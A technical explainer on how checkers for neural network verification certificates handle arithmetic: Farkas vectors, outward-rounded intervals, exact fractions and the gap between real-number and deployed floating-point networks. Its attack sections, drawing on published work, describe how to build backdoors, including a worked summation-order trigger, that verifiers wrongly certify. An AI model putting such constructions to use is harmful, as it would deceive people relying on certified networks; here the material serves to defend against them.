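# Exact Rational and Outward-Rounded Interval Arithmetic in Checkers for Neural Network Verification Certificates

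## What a certificate checker does

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network meets a stated property on every input in some region. Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs, so some can export a certificate. A much smaller program, the checker, can use the data in this certificate to confirm the result without repeating the search. A checker mostly adds, multiplies and compares numbers. It can do this arithmetic exactly, using fractions, or approximately, using intervals that allow for rounding error.

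### Queries and verdicts

The networks are mostly rectified linear unit (ReLU) networks, whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant to get a total b, and outputs ReLU(b) = max(b, 0). The neuron is active if b is positive and inactive otherwise. The output layer omits the ReLU. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to reason about. However, a network of 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 patterns.

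A verification query is the question of whether some input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) illustrates this with the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier receives the negation of this property, that some input in the corresponding box of positions and speeds produces "clear of conflict". The network's smallest output determines the advisory, so the forbidden outputs are the solutions of a few linear inequalities. The usual file formats are ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the input and output conditions.

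A verifier can return two conclusive verdicts. SAT (satisfiable) means that some input violates the property, and the verifier returns that input as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

Anyone can confirm a SAT verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but a network run in floating point gives slightly different outputs on different software, and this can decide the verdict when the output is near the boundary of the forbidden region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the organisers of this yearly contest re-ran every submitted counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. They allowed no tolerance on the input. If the output missed the forbidden region by no more than 10⁻⁴, the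 tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to overrule another tool's UNSAT.

An UNSAT verdict comes with nothing that others can run to check it. When tools disagreed, the competition put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation, so an UNSAT verdict stood unless somebody produced a valid counterexample. The entrant SobolBox works by sampling and optimising, and its author calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound"; the results table lists 204 of them. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory UNSAT proofs "a longer term goal".

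Deciding verification queries is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks with simple bounds on inputs and outputs. A counterexample is a short proof of SAT, but some UNSAT queries most likely have no short proof, because short proofs for all of them would imply NP = coNP. An UNSAT certificate may therefore have to be long, though a designer can hope to make each piece of it easy to check.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, reports the view that it is close to infeasible to prove the correctness of a mature verifier, a complex library that runs on several platforms. The alternative is to check the evidence the verifier produces. She requires the checker to be significantly simpler than the verifier and to offer strong guarantees that its own code is correct.

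### A tree with a contradiction at every leaf

For neural networks, the technique goes back to Isac, Barrett and colleagues, who added it to the Marabou verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Their running example is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLU neurons in a row. The first computes f1 = ReLU(b1), where b1 = x1 − x2. The second computes f2 = ReLU(b2), where b2 = −2·f1, and the output y equals f2. The query is whether any input with x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1] gives a y in [0.25, 0.5].

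On that box x1 − x2 is at least 1, so b2 is at most −2, the second neuron is inactive and y is always 0. A person sees this quickly, but a certificate has to break the reasoning into steps that need no insight.

The verifier shows that a query has no solution by splitting it into cases. Each ReLU, with input b and output f, is either active, which means f = b and b ≥ 0, or inactive, which means f = 0 and b ≤ 0. The verifier picks a ReLU, splits the query into these two cases, and keeps splitting any case it cannot resolve, which produces a tree. Every possible input falls into at least one leaf, because it satisfies at least one side of each split. If no leaf contains a solution, the original query has none.

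Inside a leaf only linear equations and bounds remain. Take the leaf of the example in which both neurons are active. Five equations hold there, and the certificate supplies one multiplier for each:

| Equation | Where it comes from | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | input to the first neuron | −2 | −2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·b1 |
| −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 | input to the second neuron | 1 | −b2 − 2·f1 |
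| f2 − y = 0 | output | 0 | 0 |
| b1 − f1 = 0 | first neuron active | −2 | −2·b1 + 2·f1 |
| b2 − f2 = 0 | second neuron active | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the last column cancels the terms in b1 and f1 and leaves −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. The query gives x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1, and the active case gives b2 ≥ 0, so the left side is at most −2·2 + 2·1 − 0 = −2. It therefore cannot equal 0, so the leaf is empty.

The multipliers (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) form a Farkas vector, named after Farkas' lemma in linear programming. By this lemma, a system of linear equations with bounds on its variables has either a solution or such a vector, but not both. To test any such vector, the checker combines the equations using the multipliers to get one coefficient per variable. It then multiplies each positive coefficient by its variable's upper bound and each negative one by the lower bound, adds the results, and accepts the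 vector if the total is below zero.

The test is valid wherever the multipliers came from. Every real solution satisfies any combination of the equations, so a bad vector may fail to prove the leaf empty, but it cannot prove a nonempty leaf empty. Flipping the sign of every multiplier in the example gives the combined equation 2·x1 − 2·x2 + b2 = 0. With b2 ≤ 0.5, its left side can reach 8.5, so the checker rejects the vector. The verifier can therefore find its multipliers by any method, including fast, inexact arithmetic. Marabou gets them by recording which equations it uses, and how many times, at each step of deriving bounds. It derives b1 ≥ 1 from the first equation, then f1 ≥ 1 using the fourth, then b2 ≤ −2 using the second.

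The other two leaves are easier. With the first neuron inactive, b1 ≤ 0, and the single multiplier −1 on the first equation gives −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0. The left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it cannot be 0. With the first neuron active and the second inactive, the query requires f2 ≥ 0.25 but the case sets f2 = 0, so the certificate only needs to name f2.

The checker walks the tree. It confirms that the equations and bounds at the root match the query, that the two children of each split are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, and that the vector at each leaf proves that the constraints there have no solution. The published example also includes, for illustration, the assumption that b1 ≤ 0.5, although every input in the box makes b1 at least 1. The three leaf proofs never use that bound, but a checker that accepted such bounds at the root without justification would pass certificates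 that prove nothing about the query.

Certificates in practice also contain lemmas, which are bounds that follow from a ReLU and not from the linear equations alone. If f = ReLU(b) and f ≤ 5, then b ≤ 5, because b never exceeds f. The certificate includes the name of the rule and a Farkas vector for f ≤ 5. The checker compares the rule with a fixed list of permitted ones, and none of these steps needs division.

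Isac and colleagues tested proof recording and checking on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 to be UNSAT. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than answering the queries. The 113 proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 each. The size of these certificates remains a common complaint. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) traced which lemmas each contradiction depends on and removed the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark.

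### Linear bounds

The fastest verifiers at VNN-COMP 2026 instead pass linear bounds from layer to layer, and they produce a different kind of certificate. A ReLU whose input may have either sign is not linear, but it lies between two straight lines: if b ranges over [−1, 3], then ReLU(b) is at most 0.75·(b + 1) and at least α·b for any α between 0 and 1. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the competition's winner, explains how substituting such lines through the whole network gives a single linear lower bound, a·x + c, on the quantity that must stay positive. The verifier can minimize this bound over the input box without a search, by setting each variable to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative. If the minimum is positive, the property holds on the box; if not, the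 verifier splits the box, or a ReLU, and tries again. The toy network needs no splits, because its first neuron is active on the entire box. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks certificates of this kind in the proof assistant Lean. Its certificates contain a range for the input of each ReLU, the linear bounds at each step, the chosen values of α and, where the verifier has split on ReLUs, further multipliers for those cases. The checker redoes each step and accepts only if its results agree with the bounds in the certificate.

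### Numbers, rounding and trust

Checking either kind of certificate ends with deciding whether a sum of products falls on the right side of a threshold. This is easy in the toy leaf, where the sum is −2 and the threshold is 0. In a real network, the sum has hundreds of terms, and its distance from the threshold, called the margin, may be tiny.

Computers usually do such sums in floating point. A floating-point number has a fixed count of significant bits and an exponent that places the binary point. The IEEE 754 standard defines the common formats binary32, with 24 significant bits, and binary64, with 53. Every finite floating-point number is a dyadic rational, which is an integer times a power of two (0.25 is 1 × 2^-2). The number 0.1 is not a dyadic rational, so a program that reads it into binary64 stores 3602879701896397 / 2^55, which is slightly larger.

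Sums, differences and products of dyadic rationals are also dyadic, but they may need more bits than the format has, in which case the processor rounds. Suppose the four products in some leaf are 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5, added in that order. Their exact sum is 0.5, which is not below zero, so the vector proves nothing. In binary32, however, the exact result of the first addition, 16,777,217, needs 25 bits, and rounding to nearest changes it to 16,777,216. The final total is then −0.5, and the checker accepts. This is a false accept, the one mistake a checker must never make, and the same sort of error has already caused verifiers to give wrong results.

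A checker can prevent this error in two ways. It can use exact rational arithmetic, which works on fractions of integers of unlimited size, and get 0.5. Or it can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound on the true value. The rounding must then go outward, down for the lower bound and up for the upper. With upward rounding, the first addition gives 16,777,218 and the total is 1.5. This is higher than the exact answer but still a valid upper bound, and the checker correctly refuses the leaf.

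The trusted base of a checker is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to imply the claim. It excludes the verifier and the certificate, but includes the code that reads the network and the query, the code that builds the equations and walks the tree, the arithmetic, the compiler and the processor. Komendantskaya notes that the first checker for Marabou's proofs, written in C++, raised the question of trust again, including trust in floating-point precision. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a later checker whose core its developers verified in a theorem prover.

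Exact fractions eliminate the need to trust rounding, but they can grow long. The product of two binary32 numbers may need 48 bits, and as a value passes through the layers, each weight that multiplies it can add up to 24 more, not counting growth from additions. Interval endpoints take a fixed number of bits, and processors handle them fast. The intervals' guarantee holds only if every operation rounds in the intended direction on the machine that runs the checker.

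## Deciding which network and which numbers the claim is about

Suppose a network outputs the sum 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3, and the property is that the output must not exceed 0. In decimal, the sum is exactly 0 and the property holds. A network file that stores binary64 numbers replaces 0.1 with the slightly larger 3602879701896397 / 2^55, 0.2 with twice that, and 0.3 with the slightly smaller 5404319552844595 / 2^54. The exact sum of the stored numbers is (3602879701896397 + 7205759403792794 − 10808639105689190) / 2^55 = 2^-55, so the property fails.

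A processor working in binary64 computes a third answer. The sum of the first two numbers needs 54 bits and lies halfway between two binary64 numbers. It rounds up here under the standard rule for ties, and subtracting the stored 0.3 leaves 2^-54. In binary32 the same steps give different results again, because 0.3 rounds up in that format.

| Arithmetic | binary64 | binary32 |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals, no conversion | 0 | 0 |
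| Exact sum of the stored numbers | 2^-55 | −2^-27 |
| Sum as a processor runs it in that format | 2^-54 | 0 |

A claim about a network must specify whether it covers the real-number network or the deployed one. The real-number network is the function that the stored weights define when every operation is exact. The deployed network uses the same weights but runs in floating point on particular hardware and software. A checker that uses exact rational arithmetic proves claims about the real-number network only. When it accepts, no real-valued input in the region leads to a forbidden output if the network is evaluated without rounding. In binary32, the example's property holds for both networks, but if the property instead required the output to stay below 0, only the real-number network would satisfy it.

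### Correct proofs, wrong answers

For most inputs, the gap between the two networks is far smaller than the margin, so it doesn't change the result. But attackers can look for inputs where the margin is small, or build networks in which the gap is large. The early attacks targeted complete verifiers, which always prove a property or find a counterexample, given enough time. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a complete method's guarantee depends on a reliable verifier and a network that runs in arbitrary precision. The paper used rounding errors to build networks with hidden backdoors that a complete verifier declared robust.

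In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs without changing the networks. They targeted MIPVerify, which checks whether changing each pixel of an image by at most ε can change its classification, by turning the question into an optimisation problem for the commercial solver Gurobi. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. At that point, changing the brightness factor by 10⁻⁷ was enough to lose the proof. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing class, and added random noise of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to it until a real implementation misclassified it.

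They ran this on 32 images from each of two datasets, against five ways of running the network in PyTorch, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The results depended heavily on the implementation. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of 256 cases with the other four implementations combined.

This attack failed against CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses linear bounds. CROWN could prove 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits robust but none of the darkened ones, so there was no false claim to exploit. Jia and Rinard got past it by designing their own network. They set one neuron's constant as high as possible while keeping its output at 0 in exact arithmetic, and rounding alone was enough to activate it. They warned that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary doesn't solve the problem in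 general, because whoever supplies the weights can also scale the errors.

Their counterexamples started from images with altered brightness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks on unaltered test images that found adversarial examples inside the radius the certifier had computed. These attacks exploited rounding in the certifier's arithmetic, and exact fractions or properly rounded intervals would have prevented them.

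None of this settled what happens when the checking arithmetic is itself correct. Murray (2026) tested that case in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that works in exact rational arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier compares the lead of the winning class's score over another class's score at the input x with L·ε, where L (a Lipschitz constant) limits how fast that lead can shrink as the input moves away from x. If the lead is larger than L·ε for every other class, the certifier declares x robust. L is usually an overestimate, so one might hope that the slack would absorb the network's rounding errors.

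It did not. Murray's search started from a test image, crossed to the nearest point with a different class, and then bisected the line between them for a pair of points that the certifier and the running network disagreed about. It found counterexamples for all three image classifiers in every format tried:

| Format in which the network runs | Radius ε of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| binary16 (11 significant bits) | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
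| binary32 | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| binary64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In binary32 these radii are much too small to matter in practice, since the standard radii for the same models are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. Murray searched for counterexamples at the standard radii among ordinary images with 8-bit pixels and found none. The search could have missed some, but for normally trained networks in binary32, the real-number claim seems to be a good guide to what the deployed network does.

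Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, and L does not depend on constants at all. In binary32, however, numbers near a million lie 1/16 apart, so the output layer picks up large rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another ordinary image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the two other classifiers gave 204 and 370 false certificates.

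The certifier's proof was sound and its arithmetic was exact, but its claim was about the real-number network, and the counterexamples came from the deployed network.

### When intervals cover the deployed network

Interval arithmetic can cover both the exact network and the deployed program if the checker performs the same additions and multiplications as the program, in the same order and format, on intervals with outward rounding. Every interval then contains both the exact value and the value the program computes.

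The argument covers one operation at a time. If the program adds two numbers, each inside its interval, their unrounded sum lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. The program rounds its sum to nearest, while the checker rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Rounding never puts two numbers in the wrong order, so the program's result stays inside the checker's interval. Products work the same way, with bounds taken from the smallest and largest of the four products of the ends, and computing a ReLU involves no rounding.

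If the order differs, the guarantee no longer covers the deployed network. Suppose a neuron adds the first three products of the earlier rounding example, 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, whose exact total is 1. A binary32 program that adds from left to right loses the 1 and returns 0. Fast code often keeps several running totals. With one total for the odd positions and one for the even, the large terms cancel first and the program returns 1. A checker that uses this second order computes the interval [1, 1], which correctly bounds the exact total but does not contain the 0 that the left-to-right program returns. A checker that adds from left to right computes [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

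This neuron is enough to build a backdoor. Three neurons with zero weights and a constant of 1 always output 1, and they can feed it through the weights 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. If its output is t, the last layer can add 1000·(1 − t) to the score of some class. The extra term is always 0 in exact arithmetic, but it is 1000 on a machine that adds from left to right, which makes that class win for nearly every input. An exact checker accepts a certificate for the harmless behaviour, and so does an interval checker with two running totals. The left-to-right interval checker can only bound the extra term between −1000 and 1000, so it rejects the certificate.

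Murray credits Szász and colleagues with backdoors of this sort that are triggered by the execution environment, for example by the order of summation or the precision. A verifier that makes no numerical mistakes can still accept such a network if it proves its theorem about a different order of operations from the one on the user's machine.

The checker must also compute its intervals in the program's number format or a coarser one. A checker that uses binary64 stores 16,777,217 exactly, so its interval for the left-to-right sum is [1, 1], which misses the result of a binary32 program. A coarser format is safe, as long as nothing overflows, because the rounding then goes at least as far outward. Fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a·b + c and round once instead of twice, also affect the result. Intervals that round after the product and again after the sum contain the fused result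 too, but intervals computed with the fused instruction can miss the result of a program that rounds twice.

A checker's author often cannot find out the order in which the program will add the terms, because it can change with the library, the processor and the shape of the data. ONNX files do not record it, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. A bound that holds for every order removes the need to know. For a sum of n products, standard error analysis limits the total error to ((1 + u)^n − 1) times the sum of the absolute values of the products, plus a tiny term for results close to zero. Here u is 2^-24 in binary32. For the three-term neuron this gives an error of about 6, so the range is roughly −5 to 7, which is much wider than [0, 2] but covers every order.

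A checker of Farkas vectors or linear bounds combines equations such as b1 = x1 − x2 instead of running the network forwards. A floating-point run of the network satisfies these equations only approximately, because the program rounds the subtraction. Outward rounding in the checker accounts for rounding in its own sums but not in the network, so a Farkas check in intervals proves the same claim as one in fractions.

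To cover the deployed network, the checker can widen each equation into a band. Suppose the program's rounding can disturb equation i by at most e_i. For each equation, the checker multiplies e_i by the absolute value of the equation's multiplier and adds the result to the computed total. If the total is still below zero, the leaf is empty. In the toy leaf from the previous section, x1 − x2 is at most 4, so one binary32 subtraction is off by at most 2^-22. The multiplier for that equation is −2. The other equations add no rounding error, because doubling a binary number is exact. The total therefore rises from −2 to at most −2 + 2^-21, still far below zero. Large networks need a bound e_i for every neuron, and finding good bounds is most of the work.

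### Bounding the gap separately

Murray keeps the proof about the real-number network and, working layer by layer, separately bounds how far the deployed network's output can be from that network's output. If D bounds the distance between the real and floating-point values leaving one layer, then α·D + β bounds it for the next, where α is roughly the most that the next layer's weights can stretch a vector and β covers the rounding error that layer adds. D starts at 0 because the input is already a floating-point number. The certifier also checks at each layer that no value can overflow, since the error formulas fail if one does.

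The final test is a chain of three steps, for any floating-point input x′ within ε of x. The deployed network's lead at x′ is at least the real-number lead there minus an error bound, which Murray calls E_ball because it has to hold for the whole ball around x. The real-number lead at x′ is at least the real-number lead at x minus L·ε. That lead is at least the deployed lead at x minus another error bound, E_ctr, for the centre. The certifier therefore accepts when

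deployed lead at x − L·ε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0.

The detour is necessary because the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

With this test the certifier rejected every counterexample, and on the three altered classifiers it certified nothing at the standard radii. The share of test images certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digit classifier, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Network size does not explain the larger drop, because a character classifier with the same layout as the CIFAR-10 network lost only 1.16 percentage points. Rounding error grows with the size of the values in the network, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the perturbation that the certifier has to rule out. Replacing some worst-case limits with measurements from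 a binary64 run raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. The extra test does not reduce the share certified when the network itself runs in binary64, but it certifies nothing when the network runs in binary16.

Murray's theorems hold for any order of summation within a layer, as long as the program rounds each operation to nearest in the standard way. TensorFlow breaks this condition in binary32 because it replaces extremely small results with zero. Murray gives larger constants that cover such programs, but without a machine-checked proof. The theory does not cover fused operations or special hardware kernels. Murray proved the main results in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that produced the numbers is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

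Another approach is to verify the program, written in C, with general software verification tools. Manino and colleagues give an example of what such tools can detect. In exact arithmetic, the activation function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in binary32 it gives 0.9375 for 15 and a slightly smaller number for an input slightly above 15. Eight tools tested on 912 pieces of neural network code gave correct verdicts for 11% on average and wrong ones for 3%. They rarely managed more than one layer at a time, so this approach is not yet a practical substitute for whole networks.

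The gap between the real-number network and the deployed one disappears if the deployed network corrects all its rounding errors. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting all activations to multiples of some step s0 and all weights to multiples of s1. Every exact product and sum is then a multiple of s0·s1. If s0·s1 is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value on any machine. A proof about the real-number network then applies to the deployed one. The restriction has to be in place before deployment, because a checker cannot add it to a network that somebody else runs.

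For a network that already exists in binary32, it is reasonable for a checker's theorem to be about the real-number network, with a statement to that effect next to the verdict. Anyone who needs the theorem to cover the deployed network must also supply a bound on the program's error, which the checker can subtract from the margin. If a checker computes intervals in an unspecified order and reports a guarantee for "the network", users can't tell whether the guarantee covers the real-number network or the deployed one.

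### Reading weights and bounds

Weights are easy to handle because every finite weight is a dyadic rational. The checker can convert the bits in the file to an exact fraction. It should reject infinities and NaNs, which can't be written as fractions.

A checker can end up with the wrong network if it reads the weights from decimal text. Software usually prints the binary32 number 13421773 / 2^27 as 0.1, because those digits are enough to recover it. A checker that reads 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 is checking a network with a different weight. Before it forms the fraction, the checker must either take the bits directly or convert the text back to binary32, rounding to nearest.

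Verifiers also simplify networks before they search. Many merge a layer whose ReLUs are all active on the whole region into the next layer by multiplying the weight matrices in floating point. The products are rounded, so the simplified network is not the one in the file. The checker should therefore start from the original weights and treat any merged weights as part of the certificate, which it can confirm or ignore.

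Bounds on inputs and outputs are harder, because people write them in decimals or in fractions such as 8/255, a common limit on the change to an image whose pixels have 256 levels. Since 255 is not a power of two, no binary format can hold 8/255 exactly. The nearest binary32 number, 8421505 / 2^28, is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ too large, and the nearest binary64 number is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ too small. A certificate for the binary32 radius therefore covers slightly more than the intended region, while one for the binary64 radius leaves a thin shell at the edge unproved. Adding the radius to a pixel value in floating point then rounds again.

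A checker can store 8/255 exactly as a fraction, but in binary it has to round, and it must do so in the direction that enlarges the set of possible violations. For a claim about the real-number network, this means rounding the lower bound of each input down and the upper bound up. The forbidden set of outputs also has to grow, so if outputs of 0.1 or more are forbidden, the threshold must be rounded down. Rounding to nearest in binary32 would move it up, and a network with an output of exactly 0.1 could then wrongly pass. When a decimal multiplies an output, the safe rounding direction depends on the sign of that output. It is simpler to clear the decimal by rewriting 0.1·y1 ≥ y2 as y1 ≥ 10·y2, which needs no rounding.

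Counterexamples need the opposite treatment, because an input just outside the true region does not refute the claim. Jia and Rinard computed the limits of each pixel and moved them inward, one representable number at a time, until the distance from the original pixel was at most ε in both binary32 and binary64. Murray checked the distances of his pairs in exact rational arithmetic.

If the claim concerns only a deployed network that takes binary32 inputs, the bounds of the region may also move inward, to the last binary32 number inside it. This excludes no possible input, because the network can never receive a number in between. It is safe only if the rest of the check is also about the deployed network, and it depends on where the network's input begins. Much software rescales the raw data first. In Murray's particle physics benchmark, the radius of 0.1 applies to the rescaled features,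 and a claim in those units doesn't cover rounding during the rescaling.

The sum at the start of this section shows how reading decimals as intervals can make a check fail. Outward rounding to binary64 turns each of the three numbers into a pair of neighbouring binary64 numbers with the decimal between them. Interval arithmetic on these pairs gives [−2^-53, 2^-54]. This interval contains the true value 0, but its upper end is above 0, so the checker cannot confirm that the sum does not exceed 0. An exact checker using the fractions 1/10, 1/5 and 3/10 gets 0 and confirms it. Both checkers would succeed if the margin were 10⁻⁹.

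The author of the property must decide what each number in the query means. In a VNN-LIB file, 0.1 might stand for exactly one tenth or for the binary32 number that the deployed program will compare against, which differs from one tenth by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The checker's documentation should state which reading it applies. The checker should also do the conversion itself from the original query file, which makes the code that reads the file part of the trusted base. The verifier can use any rounding in its own search. If its region is smaller than the checker's, some leaf may fail to check, causing a false reject. If the checker used the verifier's rounded bounds instead, the same mistake could cause a false accept.

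## Writing the check so that either arithmetic can decide it

Most of a checker's work is testing Farkas vectors, one for nearly every leaf. The test has two common forms, both mathematically correct. One requires certain sums to equal exactly 0, which interval arithmetic can rarely confirm. The other only requires a single sum to be negative, which both exact rational and interval arithmetic can decide.

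### Equality tests and sign tests

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses the equality form. Every constraint in a leaf becomes a row of a system Av ≤ b, where v lists all the network's variables. An equation becomes two rows, one for each direction, and a bound such as x1 ≥ 2 becomes −x1 ≤ −2. The certificate is a vector y with one multiplier per row. CheckFarkas accepts y if no multiplier is negative, yᵀA = 0 (the multiplied rows cancel in every column), and yᵀb < 0. A point that satisfied all the rows would also satisfy their sum weighted by y, which is 0 ≤ yᵀb. Since yᵀb is negative, no such point exists.

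A related algorithm, CheckEntail, confirms that the rows imply an inequality cᵀv ≤ τ by checking that yᵀA equals cᵀ and yᵀb is at most τ. Verifiers need this check to justify the tighter bounds they derive during verification.

Suppose one column of A contains the entries 3 and −1, with multipliers 1/3 and 1. In exact fractions, the weighted sum is 0. A checker that uses binary32 intervals encloses 1/3 between 11184810 / 2^25 and 11184811 / 2^25. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 then gives [−2^-24, 2^-23]. This interval contains 0 but also other numbers, so it doesn't prove that the sum is 0. More precision narrows the interval but never shrinks it to a single point. Intervals can confirm an equality only when every step is exact and the two ends coincide, as happens with multipliers like 2 or 1/4 and weights with few significant bits.

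A checker cannot safely treat small coefficients as 0. If it ignores a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ on a neuron whose value can reach a million, it drops a term of up to 1. Murray's altered classifiers had hidden neurons with values around a million.

The sign test that Isac and colleagues apply to the toy leaf does not need the columns to cancel, because every variable has a range. With c_j as the combined coefficient of variable j and [l_j, u_j] as its range, the left side is at most

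T = sum over j of max(c_j·l_j, c_j·u_j),

and the leaf is empty if T < 0.

The difference shows up when the multipliers are slightly off, as they usually are when a verifier computes them in floating point. Take the leaf from the toy network in which both neurons are active, and change its vector from (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) to (−2.001, 1, 0, −1.999, 0). The combined equation becomes

−2.001·x1 + 2.001·x2 + 0.002·b1 − b2 − 0.001·f1 = 0.

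The terms in b1 and f1 no longer cancel, but their ranges limit how much they can contribute:

| Variable | Coefficient | Range | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −2.001 | [2, 3] | −4.002 |
| x2 | 2.001 | [−1, 1] | 2.001 |
| b1 | 0.002 | [0, 4] | 0.008 |
| b2 | −1 | [0, 0.5] | 0 |
| f1 | −0.001 | [0, 4] | 0 |

The total is −1.993, so the leaf is still empty. The limit b1 ≤ 4 follows from b1 = x1 − x2 and the input box. With the extra assumption b1 ≤ 0.5 from the published example, the total would be exactly −2.000, the same as for the original vector.

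The certificate that CheckFarkas reads also contains multipliers for the bounds, which for the original leaf are 2 for x1 ≥ 2, 2 for x2 ≤ 1 and 1 for b2 ≥ 0. CheckFarkas rejects the altered vector because, with these and the new equation multipliers, four columns differ from 0 by 0.001 or 0.002. A corrected certificate uses 2.001 for each of the bounds on x1 and x2, keeps 1 for b2 ≥ 0, and adds 0.002 for b1 ≤ 4 and 0.001 for f1 ≥ 0. All columns then cancel exactly, and yᵀb is −1.993.

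The sign test makes the same correction automatically. For each variable, it chooses the lower or upper bound by the sign of the coefficient and multiplies that bound by the coefficient's absolute value. The columns cancel by construction, so the checker has no equality to test and the certificate can omit the multipliers for bounds. In the bounded version of CheckEntail, the checker adds the maximum of (c − yᵀA)·v over the ranges to yᵀb and compares the sum with τ.

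An interval checker encloses each coefficient in an interval and rounds T upward. For the altered leaf, it computes a value just above −1.993 and accepts. In the column with the multiplier 1/3, the leftover coefficient has absolute value at most 2^-23, so on a variable with range [0, 4] it adds at most 2^-21 to the total.

An equality check causes trouble only when it compares computed results. When a verifier splits an input range, the checker must confirm that one half ends where the other begins, but this only compares two stored numbers, which either arithmetic can do exactly.

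When a true claim has no margin, exact rational arithmetic can still verify it, but interval arithmetic may not. Gokavarapu gives the example of two neurons z1 = ReLU(x1 − 3/4) and z2 = ReLU(x2 − 3/4) on the unit square, with the property z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2. The sum reaches 1/2 at the corner (1, 1). CheckEntail combines x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4 with the multipliers 1/4, 1/4, 1 and 1 and gets exactly 1/2. Intervals would also succeed here, because all the numbers are short dyadic rationals. With ordinary trained weights, outward rounding would push the interval's upper end slightly above the threshold, and the checker would reject a true claim.

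A Farkas vector can't prove this property in either arithmetic, because a violation means z1 + z2 > 1/2 and the rows of the system cannot express a strict inequality. Gokavarapu replaces it with z1 + z2 ≥ 7/12, but refuting that proves only that the sum stays below 7/12. This problem does not arise when the forbidden region includes its boundary.

### Leftover terms in mathematical optimisation

Optimisation researchers call the sign test's correction safe bounding, and they have used it at a much larger scale. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, trace it to a 2004 paper by Neumaier and Shcherbina, who used interval arithmetic. Hoen and Gleixner rechecked the decisions of SCIP, an open-source solver for linear problems in which some variables must be integers. Like a neural network verifier, SCIP searches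 a tree and discards leaves based on floating-point calculations. They tried safe bounding and other floating-point checks first, and used exact methods, which take more computation, only when those checks failed.

On 57 easy problems, the floating-point checks settled 93.76% of about 20 million leaves. On 50 problems chosen for being numerically difficult, they settled 99.69% of 8.4 million. These shares fell to 65.18% and 94.89%, respectively, on problems with unbounded variables, because even a tiny leftover coefficient contributes an infinite amount if its variable is unbounded. On the easy problems, the share of leaves that needed an exact linear programming solver rose from 2.85% to 29.89%.

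This weakness mostly doesn't affect neural network queries. The input region is usually a box, so every neuron has a finite range, which the checker can compute layer by layer or confirm from lemmas in the certificate. The ranges don't need to be tight, since a thousand leftover coefficients of 10⁻¹², on variables no larger than 1,000 in absolute value, add at most 10⁻⁶ to the total. If a query leaves some variable unbounded, that variable's coefficient has to cancel exactly, and rational arithmetic is the safer choice.

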